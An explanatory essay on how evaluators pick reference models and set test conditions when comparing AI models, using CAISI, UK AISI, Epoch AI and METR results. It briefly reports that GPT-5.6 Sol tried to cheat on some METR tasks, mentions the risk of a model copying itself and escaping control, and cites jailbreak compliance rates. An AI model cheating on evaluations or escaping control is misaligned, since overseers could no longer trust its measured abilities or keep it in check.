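# Comparing AI models released at different times: choosing reference models and interpreting the results

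## What a comparison between models consists of and what it is for

AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers test new AI models on sets of tasks and usually interpret the scores by comparing them with those of earlier models. GLM-5.2 is a typical case. The Chinese company Z.ai released it on June 16, 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that evaluates AI models, tested it over the next three weeks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the model's overall capabilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. It describes the model's cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software weaknesses, as similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

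Someone who has worked with GPT-5.2 learns something from that description at once. The scores behind it are harder to read. Here are three of them, in per cent, with the results of three other models that CAISI tested:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
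| OTIS AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

GLM-5.2's scores can mislead when read without the other columns in the table. It scores 98.6% in mathematics, but every model in the table scores 97% or more, so the result hardly separates it from the others. Its 41.7% on PortBench is more informative, because it is about level with DeepSeek V4 Pro, another leading Chinese model, and 36 points below GPT-5.5. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and blocs, likewise recommends baselines because without one a reader cannot tell whether 10% on a test is a strong or a poor result.

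Earlier models make useful baselines because people already have experience of them. By July 2026 the public had used GPT-5.2 for half a year, so they could use the comparison to judge roughly how capable a model that few people had tried was. The judgment is only rough because two models with similar total scores can have different strengths. Z.ai ranked its own GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

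### The parts of a comparison

The target model is the new model that an evaluation is about. Reference models are other models, usually earlier ones, whose results help to interpret the target's. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 is the target model, and GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 are reference models.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and the score is the percentage that a model answers correctly. GPQA's questions are public, so they can end up in a model's training data, by design or by accident. The makers of a held-out benchmark guard against this by keeping the tasks private. In PortBench, a held-out benchmark built by CAISI, the model receives a command-line program in one programming language and has to reproduce it in another, and hidden tests check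 the result.

Tasks like PortBench's take many steps, and the model has to run commands, read the output and try again. A model by itself only produces text, so it needs a scaffold (often called a "harness"), which is software that supplies prompts, tools and repeated turns. CAISI used a simple general-purpose scaffold that comes with Inspect, a software package for running evaluations. CAISI also set a token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write while attempting a task (a token is a word or a piece of one). For PortBench the budget was one million weighted tokens, with text the model writes counting in full and text it reads counting at a fraction.

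Elicitation is the effort testers put into prompts, tools and settings to bring out what a model can do. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on the mathematics benchmarks with a prompt written by Z.ai, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence figure. Without that prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower.

### What a score belongs to

A score applies to a particular version of a model, run with particular settings, in one scaffold, under one budget and one scoring rule, though news reports tend to give only the model's name. Evaluators do not yet agree on how to set these conditions. CAISI wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

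A model's name doesn't fully identify the version tested. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed form because Z.ai seems to serve that form to users, then reproduced two of the company's published scores to check that nothing had gone wrong. The hosting company can also affect an open-weight model's scores. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks and collects results, sent the same GPQA Diamond questions to the same open models through different hosts and got different scores, partly because some hosts cut answers short or returned errors. Evaluation settings can also cause unexplained gaps. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch attributes the gap to different settings but cannot say which ones, because testers often don't report the prompt and other details.

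Scaffolds have larger effects, at least on tasks with many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming issues, Epoch reports that changing the scaffold alone makes a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The token budget can matter even more. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures how long a skilled person would need for the cyber tasks that a model completes with 80% reliability. In its *More compute, more capability*, this time rises from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours for one recent model when the budget increases from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

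The result also depends on the scoring rule. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated a similar time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 50% reliability, and found that the model had tried to cheat on some tasks. The estimate is about 11 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours if METR discards them, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

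A little notation shows what this does to a comparison. Write s(m, c) for the score of model m under conditions c, where c covers everything apart from the model. If a new model ran under conditions c₁ and an old one under c₂, the difference between their scores splits into two parts:

s(new, c₁) − s(old, c₂) = [s(new, c₁) − s(new, c₂)] + [s(new, c₂) − s(old, c₂)]

The first bracket is the effect of the conditions on the new model. Only the second compares the two models on equal terms.

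Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, provide an example. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the benchmark's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in a second harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Press reports compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrects the outlet's own coverage, points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. Of the 92.1-point gap, 37.2 points come from the change in harness and reasoning setting, and 54.9 points are the difference between the two models in the same harness.

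Even the 54.9-point gap is specific to that harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also did far better once the software retained its reasoning and condensed its conversations. If both models ran in a harness with those features, the gap would be different again and just as valid.

### Four questions

People ask for comparisons between models for different reasons, and the right reference models depend on the reason.

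A company choosing a model wants to know which one does better on its kind of task. The useful reference models are those it could use instead at a similar price, regardless of age. When CAISI (2026) compared the running costs of DeepSeek V4 Pro with those of US models, it excluded every US model that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token. That left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. The evidence for this kind of question is a side-by-side run on the same tasks, and assembling a comparison from separate reports is risky. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on known software flaws. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation published later the same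 month, reports 24% for GLM-5.2 and 32% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Comparing Kimi K3's 32% with the earlier figure would overstate its lead over GLM-5.2.

To measure how fast capability is advancing, researchers need a series of frontier models released over a year or more, each more capable on the chosen measure than every earlier model in the group under study. UK AISI ran seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a simulated attack on a corporate network. With ten million tokens per attempt, the average number of steps completed, out of 32, rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. The old models must still be available, and the tasks must suit both the oldest and the newest models. On a different set of cyber tasks, UK AISI found that two 2026 models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved nearly all of the longest ones, so the set could no longer be used to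 measure the limits of their abilities. The measured speed also depends on the test conditions. For models from the past year, UK AISI's trend in cyber time horizons is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

Governments in particular want to know how far one developer or country trails another. CAISI is responsible for assessing the state of international AI competition, so its reports on Chinese models use US models as references. The answer is usually given as a capability lag, the time between a model's release and that of an earlier model with about the same measured capability. To find the earlier model, an evaluator needs the leader's past models at short intervals, a way to combine many benchmarks into one scale, and benchmarks that neither side has picked to its own advantage. CAISI combines benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational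 testing. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. On CAISI's suite, which CAISI had fixed beforehand and which includes held-out benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, which was then eight months old. The two estimates use nearly the same reference models, so the choice of benchmarks accounts for most of the six-month difference.

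Safety evaluators and policymakers ask whether a new model adds danger or benefit to what already exists. Their main reference is the most capable model that the relevant people can already use, together with what those people can do without AI. Benchmark scores provide only part of the evidence. When METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had already concluded that small steps beyond GPT-5 were unlikely to create certain serious risks, including a model that copies itself and escapes control. It therefore had to establish that the new model was such a step. METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, which was in line with the existing trend. It also relied on there being no risky changes in the model's architecture, its training incentives or the ways it could act, which benchmark scores do not reveal.

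The joint evaluation of Kimi K3 shows how much the conclusion can depend on the reference model. On the simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable US models and 11 for GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model in this field. Compared with the US models, Moonshot AI was well behind the frontier. For someone worried about misuse, the comparison with GLM-5.2 matters more, because Moonshot AI was about to release the weights, and anyone could then download a model better at attacking networks than any earlier open-weight one. The US scores also need careful interpretation here, because the evaluators had switched off the filters and classifiers around those models to measure their full ability, while the public gets the models with the filters on.

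### The dates attached to a model

Three of these questions involve time, and a model has more than one date. Its training data end at some point, and the model has learned nothing from texts written later. This date affects whether the model could have seen a benchmark in advance. *SlopBench* (2026), a test of repetitive AI writing, notes that any model trained after its publication may have seen its public prompts. The model is finished later, when training ends. The developer's staff may start to use it well before anyone outside does, and some models are never deployed outside the company. For example, Epoch AI has no results of its own for PaLM and Gopher, two earlier models from Google and DeepMind, because the companies deployed them only internally.

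A limited preview for selected outsiders often comes next. METR published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026, almost two weeks before the date on OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the launch. Public release can also come in stages. OpenAI opened GPT-6 Astra to some organisations first, then to paying subscribers and software developers over the following days. Kimi K3 came out on July 16, with the release of its weights planned for July 27.

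Evaluators nearly always date a model by its public release. This date is recorded for almost every model and outsiders can check it, whereas developers seldom disclose when training ended or when their staff began using a model. It is also close to the date that matters for questions about public risk, since most people cannot use or misuse a model before then (for open-weight models, the date the weights were released is the better choice).

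For the other questions, the release date is a proxy for the end of training, and the error depends on how long developers hold finished models back. If a leading company holds each model for three months and a follower releases at once, a lag of eight months between their release dates corresponds to eleven months between the ends of training. The delay distorts estimates of the speed of progress only when it changes. If a developer finishes two models 24 months apart, and releases the first after six months and the second after two, the releases are 20 months apart, and progress looks 20% faster than it was.

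## Choosing the reference models

An evaluator who has settled the question and the dates still has dozens of models to choose from, and the choice can decide whether the target model looks strong or weak. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025. CAISI tested it the same month and published its scores beside those of six older models. Four of the six are enough to show the problem (scores in per cent):

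| Model | Developer and type | SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | Cybench (hacking exercises) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | target model | 56.2 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Chinese rival, open-weight | 54.8 | 40.0 |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI, open-weight | 42.6 | 49.5 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, closed | 63.0 | 73.5 |
| Opus 4 | Anthropic, closed | 66.7 | 46.9 |

On software, Kimi K2 Thinking is 14 points ahead of gpt-oss, about level with DeepSeek V3.1 and 10 points behind Opus 4. On hacking exercises, it is almost 10 points behind gpt-oss and more than 33 behind GPT-5. A writer could use accurate numbers from this table to report either a clear win or a clear defeat, depending on which pair of scores they chose.

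### What each kind of reference model shows

Comparing a new model with the same developer's previous one shows what the developer's latest work achieved. At the end of July 2026, DeepSeek updated V4 Flash, the smaller companion of V4 Pro. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the update raised the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations, from 40 to 50, above the larger V4 Pro's 44. Kimi K3 scored 57 on the same index, and the gain alone doesn't show whether DeepSeek was catching up with the leaders, because rivals may also have improved in those months. The new and previous models should also be of the same class, because the difference between a new large model and an old small one includes the effect of size.

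To find out how far a model is from the frontier, evaluators compare it with the strongest model available on the same date, but which model is strongest depends on the benchmark. In the CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, Anthropic's Mythos Preview leads on ExploitBench with 57.2%, against 40.7% for GPT-5.5. On CTF-Archive Diamond, a set of difficult hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 leads with 70.5%, against 65.6% for Mythos Preview. An evaluator who uses the winner of each benchmark as the reference therefore compares the target with a set of scores that no single model achieved. Comparisons with a group average can be hard to reproduce. For the simulated corporate network, UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with the average of "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" but did not name them, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. A model far behind the frontier can also still be capable. Kimi K3 completed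 11.5 fewer steps on average than the US group, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

An older model with a long record of public use gives readers something they know, and it ties the new results to earlier reports. The danger is that readers take the old model for its developer's present level. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which some readers will shorten to "DeepSeek has caught up with OpenAI". By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which scored 1260 on CAISI's capability scale, against 800 for V4 Pro. On that scale 200 points multiply the odds of solving a task by three, so a gap of 460 points multiplies them by about twelve. (The supply of old models is also limited, since developers retire them or change them under the same name.)

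Comparing models of equal price shows what a buyer gets for the money. It doesn't reliably show which company has the better technology, because a company's cheap model may be much weaker than its best one. V4 Pro scored a little higher than GPT-5.4 mini, at 800 against 749, but this doesn't show how V4 Pro compares with GPT-5.5.

For questions about misuse or independence from a supplier, the natural reference is an equally open model, as GLM-5.2 was in the evaluation of Kimi K3. The likely mistake here is to treat all models with downloadable weights as equally accessible. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's data-centre chips, which few private users have. A small open-weight model that runs on a laptop may give an ability to many more people than a stronger one that needs a server, so an evaluator interested in wide access should choose a reference with similar hardware requirements as well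 as a similar licence.

Human experts are the usual non-AI baseline. Comparing a model with them helps show whether it can do work that used to need a skilled person. UK AISI and CAISI estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for the simulated network attack. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, but that doesn't show it can replace the expert, because the simulation had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately built path to the goal. The 20-hour estimate also doesn't show how many experts would finish at all.

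The way a benchmark's questions are selected can determine the human score in advance. GPQA Diamond contains only questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so the validators score 100% by construction. Other experts would probably score lower, and comparing a model's 91% with the validators' score is of little use. A useful human baseline comes from people who had no part in selecting the questions and whose time, tools and pay are reported.

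### A cost comparison with one reference model

In its comparison of running costs for DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI stated the rule that left GPT-5.4 mini as the only reference model. The rule combines a performance test on public benchmarks with a test of price per token. It is sensible in outline, because the performance test prevents a very cheap but very weak model from winning on cost, and the price test excludes models that a buyer looking for a bargain would never consider.

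Applying it is harder, because a model has no single price per token. These are the developers' list prices that CAISI used, in US dollars per million tokens:

| Kind of token | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Input, new | 1.74 | 0.75 |
| Input, stored from an earlier request | 0.0145 | 0.075 |
| Output | 3.48 | 4.50 |

V4 Pro costs 2.3 times as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input, about a fifth as much for stored input and 23% less for output. Which model is cheaper overall depends on how much of each a task uses. V4 Pro tends to be cheaper for a long programming task, in which the model rereads the same files many times, while GPT-5.4 mini tends to be cheaper for a single question about a long new document.

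CAISI gives no thresholds for either test and doesn't list the models it screened, so readers can't tell why, for example, it left out Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. In an April 2026 price comparison, the software developer Simon Willison lists that model at $0.50 for input and $3 for output, less than V4 Pro on both, so it should have passed the price test. Either it failed the performance test or CAISI never considered it.

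A filter on token prices can also remove a model that is cheap to use. If a model costs twice as much per token as V4 Pro but needs only a third of the tokens, each task costs a third less, but the filter would exclude the model before anyone measured this. The published range suggests that differences in token use were large. On a mathematics benchmark, where nearly all the cost is for output, V4 Pro would be 23% cheaper if both models wrote the same amount. It would have to write about 1.8 times as much as the other model to be 41% more expensive.

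The result of five out of seven benchmarks also depends on which benchmarks were counted. CAISI ran nine but left out PortBench, because its cost method could not yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run. These are ordinary reasons, but the two were the suite's held-out benchmarks. Of the remaining seven, three are school mathematics competitions, two are sets of science questions, one tests software engineering and one tests hacking. CAISI gave each domain equal weight when it estimated overall capability, but counting benchmarks gives mathematics three-sevenths of the weight, which is more than most buyers would give it.

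Finally, CAISI averaged costs only over tasks that both models solved. This prevents a model that gives up immediately on every hard task from looking economical. But it also leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which users still pay for and which can make up most of the bill on difficult work. On CTF-Archive Diamond, each model solved about 32% of the tasks, so the cost comparison excluded at least 68% of them.

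Comparing costs only on the tasks that both models solved can reverse a result. In an invented example, two models solve the same 32 tasks out of 100. Model A costs $1 per success and $5 per failure, because it keeps trying until its budget runs out. Model B costs $1.50 per success and $2 per failure. A is a third cheaper on the tasks both solved, but on all 100 tasks A costs $372 and B costs $184. An evaluator can guard against this by also reporting total spending divided by the number of tasks solved, which is $11.63 for A and $5.75 for B.

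CAISI's evidence shows only that, at April 2026 list prices, V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on most of the public benchmarks tested, for tasks both models could do. CAISI concludes more broadly in its summary that V4 Pro is more cost efficient than "other models of similar capability", but it compared V4 Pro's cost with that of only one US model and no Chinese models. If CAISI had included more reference models and compared V4 Pro with the cheapest of them on each benchmark, V4 Pro could have kept its five wins or lost some, but it could hardly have gained any. Such results also go out of date quickly. By August 2026, after OpenAI had cut its prices, *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* was comparing the updated V4 Flash, at $0.03 per task, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, at $0.05.

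### The models of September 2025

Seven months before the V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI had reached the opposite conclusion about cost. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against four US models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) and announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable US models. This conclusion also came from a single pair of models. One US model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. The two findings don't contradict each other, because both DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models had changed by April 2026. But they show that a claim about "US models" or "DeepSeek models" can rest on a comparison of just two models.

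The four US models were well chosen for several purposes. GPT-5 represented the frontier, GPT-5 mini represented low-cost models, gpt-oss represented open-weight models, and Opus 4 added a second company. But two companies are a narrow basis for statements about a country. Hansen (2025), a reporter for MeriTalk, pointed out that the set left out xAI's Grok, which has a record of misinformation and hateful language. The omission matters more for the safety results than for the capability results. CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Including a US model with weaker refusals might have raised the US figure.

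The DeepSeek models in CAISI's comparison were out of date almost at once. CAISI published its results on September 30, and Tom's Hardware noted that DeepSeek released V3.2 the same week. CAISI could not have run 19 benchmarks on a model that had only just appeared. The problem was that its announcement said in the present tense that DeepSeek's models lag behind. The claim would have stayed accurate if CAISI had written that V3.1 was the best DeepSeek model it had tested by a stated date.

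The omission is harder to justify in the evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out ten weeks later. CAISI kept GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss and the three earlier DeepSeek models. Keeping them was useful because it let CAISI say that Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on V3.1. But CAISI also called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, when the only other Chinese models in its table of capability scores were the three from DeepSeek that it had tested in September, and V3.2 was still missing. Old reference models can show how much has changed since an earlier evaluation, but showing that a model is the best requires comparing it with its current rivals.

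### Reference models that the public cannot use

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 include Mythos Preview, although Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to it. On some benchmarks, using it as the reference makes a large difference. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 is 36 points behind Mythos Preview and 19 points behind GPT-5.5, the strongest publicly available model in the table. On PortBench, the two US models are two points apart, so the choice between them hardly matters.

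Whether a restricted model belongs in the comparison depends on the question. It belongs if a government wants to know what its own country's developers can build, but not if a company is choosing a product, because the company cannot buy it. A comparison between countries is also complicated by the unreleased models that Chinese developers may have and CAISI cannot test. Comparing one side's restricted models with the other's public ones would then overstate the gap. The written conclusions in the CAISI assessment avoid this for cyber capabilities by comparing GLM-5.2 with "publicly released models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5".

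CAISI also used different reference models for different questions within the same report. For capabilities, it used Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off. To test how easily users could misuse the models, it dropped Mythos Preview, added Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and ran all the US models as released to the public. A reader who combined a capability score from one part with a refusal rate from the other would be describing a product nobody can obtain. Independent researchers also cannot rerun restricted reference models, so they have to take the evaluator's figures on trust.

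### Launch tables

Developers usually announce a model with a table comparing its scores with those of rivals, and they choose both the rivals and the benchmarks. When DeepSeek launched V4 Pro in April 2026, its table included Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models. In *Model Drop* (2026), the newsletter handyai objected that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were already a generation old. Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 a week earlier, on April 16, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on the day the newsletter appeared.

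The complaint about GPT-5.5 is weak, as the newsletter partly concedes, because DeepSeek could not have tested a model that had only just come out. A week was tight but possible for testing Opus 4.7, at least on the shorter benchmarks, and DeepSeek could have noted that newer models existed. To include these models, the newsletter placed DeepSeek's figures beside those that Anthropic and OpenAI had published. This mixes test conditions, so the comparison is better for spotting large gaps than for ranking close scores.

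A missing subject area is harder to notice than a missing rival model. In its launch material for GLM-5.2, Z.ai claimed first place among open models on standard coding benchmarks. According to CAISI, Z.ai reported no results for cyber capabilities, resistance to attacks that hijack an agent, or safeguards. The model probably led all other open-weight models in cyber capabilities, so missing results do not always indicate a weakness.

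*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) gives an indication of how common selective reporting is. It covers the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark, and together they named 231. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) in the announcement of only one model. Even the most popular, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements analysed. If developers chose benchmarks independently of one another, two announcements picked at random would both include it about 22% of the time (0.468 × 0.468). For the fifteenth most common benchmark, which appeared in 16.0% of announcements, the figure would be below 3%.

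Announcements also label the same benchmark differently. Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of the announcements that used LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, presented it as a test of coding. Others listed it under reasoning or agents, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". The "reasoning" rows in two tables can therefore contain different tests.

These counts show that launch announcements are hard to compare, but they don't prove that developers hid bad results. More than a quarter of the benchmarks dated from 2025, so developers had little time to adopt them, and some test specialised skills that only a few models are built for. Baack and colleagues also looked only at announcements and company blogs, while developers often publish further scores in technical reports. They counted benchmarks, not rival models, so we still don't know how often developers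 leave out the strongest competitor.

### Publishing the best of many attempts

A developer can also select among its own models before publishing a score. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and a statistical method turns the votes into a rating for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the result they liked. Between January and March 2025, it counted 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

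Choosing the best of several scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good. Every rating contains some random error, because it rests on a limited number of votes. If a developer submits N versions with measured ratings r₁ to r_N and publishes the highest, the expected value of the published rating is greater than that of any single one:

E[max(r₁, …, r_N)] > E[r₁]

To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice without telling the site. One copy was rated 1052 and the other 1069, a gap of 17 points, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the standard error was about 10. If 27 identical versions were rated with errors of that size, the highest rating would on average be about two standard errors, or 20 points, too high.

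Real versions differ in quality, so selecting the highest-rated one partly finds a version that voters prefer, which is a legitimate aim of testing, and partly rewards luck. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, the ratings were 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The size of the effect for many versions is uncertain. In their simulations, they report a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Several of them work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the site, and they disclose this. The experiment with identical copies is still useful evidence, because its logic does not depend on anyone's motives.

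"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that Chatbot Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company may test at once, for example to three. An evaluator who takes ratings from a leaderboard can check whether the version that earned the rating is the one the public can use, since Chatbot Arena did not guarantee this. A rating that may be the highest among 27 versions is also a poor reference for a target model that had only one version tested.

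### A procedure for choosing

Evaluators are exposed to the same effect when they choose reference models. Someone who tries five of them and reports the one that gives the most striking contrast has published the best of five, and may not even have noticed. The remedy is to settle the choice before the results are in, as CAISI did with its benchmarks for V4 Pro:

1. Write the question in one sentence and name the people who will use the answer. "Can a US company get the same work done more cheaply with a US model than with V4 Pro?" already settles that restricted models are out and that price matters.

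2. Fix the selection rule before seeing the target's results. The rule should give the pool of candidates, a cut-off date that applies to both sides, the thresholds and the number of models to keep. For V4 Pro it might admit every US model on public sale on a given day whose price for a stated mix of tokens is at most 1.5 times V4 Pro's, then keep the three that come closest to V4 Pro on named public benchmarks. Similarity can only be judged once V4 Pro has scores, so here the evaluator fixes the method in advance and lets it produce the names.

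3. Include at least one older model that readers know and that appeared in earlier evaluations, and at least one current rival. If the budget allows only two reference models, these are the two to run.

4. Decide beforehand what happens when a new model comes out during the work. The evaluator can run it on a small part of the tasks or name it in the report as untested. Adding it only when it strengthens the conclusion would defeat the purpose of the rule.

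5. If two reference models fit the rule equally well, report the results for both. Where they lead to different conclusions, the difference belongs in the summary.

6. Publish a list of the models left out, with a reason for each. Exceptions to the rule go on the same list, because a rule fixed in advance sometimes produces an absurd choice and the evaluator then has to depart from it. In the V4 Pro comparison, one line on Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with its price, its score and the threshold it missed, would have let readers check why only GPT-5.4 mini remained.

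## Running every model under comparable conditions

The evaluator has to run the reference models and the target model so that differences in score come from the models themselves. Even on a simple multiple-choice test, scores can differ for other reasons. To run GPQA Diamond, an evaluator needs the questions with their four possible answers, a prompt, and a temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Epoch AI compared four software packages that evaluators use for this test and found that each used a different prompt, and that their default temperatures were 0, 0.5 or 1.

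### From the prompt to the score

With current models, these choices matter little on a test of this kind. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. That range is within the noise for a test of 198 questions, and scores varied about as much when the settings stayed the same. Earlier models were more sensitive. Yi-34B-Chat, an open-weight model, scored 15% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's runs, although guessing would give 25%. It often failed to write its answer in the required format, and the scoring software counted those answers as wrong. Anyone who uses old models as references should read some of their answers, because part of an apparent gain over several years may come from newer models following the format more reliably.

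On tasks with many steps, the scaffold affects results more than anything else in the test setup. Among other things, it determines how much of the model's earlier work stays in its context. In Epoch AI's figures for SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold made a difference of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Because the effect differs between models, the gap between two models can also change with the scaffold.

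Coding tasks also need an environment where the model can run programs, usually a sealed-off system called a container. Evaluators leave out tasks that fail to run there. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI uses 484, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, its documentation for the benchmark. Leaving out the 16 problems Epoch AI omits would change GPT-5 mini's score on one public leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%. Opportunities to cheat matter more than missing tasks. The later history of each code repository contains the human solution, so Epoch AI deletes that history and cuts off the network.

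Finally, software or another model scores the output. On some benchmarks, a second model instead plays the customer in a simulated conversation. Changing the model used for either role can change the scores considerably, so it should be the same for every model in a comparison.

### How the evaluator reaches the model

Evaluators reach most models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Many companies accept the request format of OpenAI's Chat Completions API, so testing every model through it is convenient. But the common format can lower some models' scores. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the common one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service conversations. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified with its newer Responses API. Both companies have an interest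 in promoting these interfaces, but an evaluator can check their claims by running the same tasks through the promoted interface and the common one.

For open-weight models, evaluators also have to choose a host. In Epoch AI's tests, hosts were noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6, then a new model, than the more established Qwen3. The software that runs a new model tends to have bugs at release, which hosts fix over the following weeks. This puts the target model at a disadvantage, because it is usually the newest in the comparison. If a host returns errors on a tenth of the questions and the evaluator counts them as wrong answers, a model that would have scored 85% gets 76.5%. Epoch AI counted errors this way in its experiment on hosts but normally resolves them before it publishes a score.

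Other faults produce no error message. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many hosts, failed to pass the reasoning level for gpt-oss on to Amazon's Bedrock service. The only sign of the fault was that the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels.

In February 2026 Epoch AI improved its tools, environment and token limits for SWE-bench Verified and reran its main models. The same models scored significantly higher. The default chart now shows only results from the new version, so that readers don't mistake the better setup for progress in AI. As a result, older models disappear from the chart unless someone reruns them. Readers also can't tell from the rerun which improvement helped most, because Epoch made them together.

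An evaluator's scores can stay below the developer's even after the evaluator improves its setup. GPT-5.1 scored 68% on the new version of Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified evaluation, against 76.3% in OpenAI's own report, according to gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified*. The post attributes the gap to the scaffold, but the two runs could also have differed in token budget, reasoning level or choice of problems.

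### What a token budget does to the comparison

A model that can keep working for longer usually solves more tasks, so a comparison needs a limit that applies to every model. CAISI sets its limits in weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Output is the text the model writes. Unique input is the text it reads, counted once. Total input counts the same text again at every step, because the scaffold resends the conversation so far each time. New text therefore counts at 25% on the first reading and at 2% on every later one. Commercial prices have a similar structure: for GPT-5.4 mini, new input costs 17% as much as output, and stored input less than 2%.

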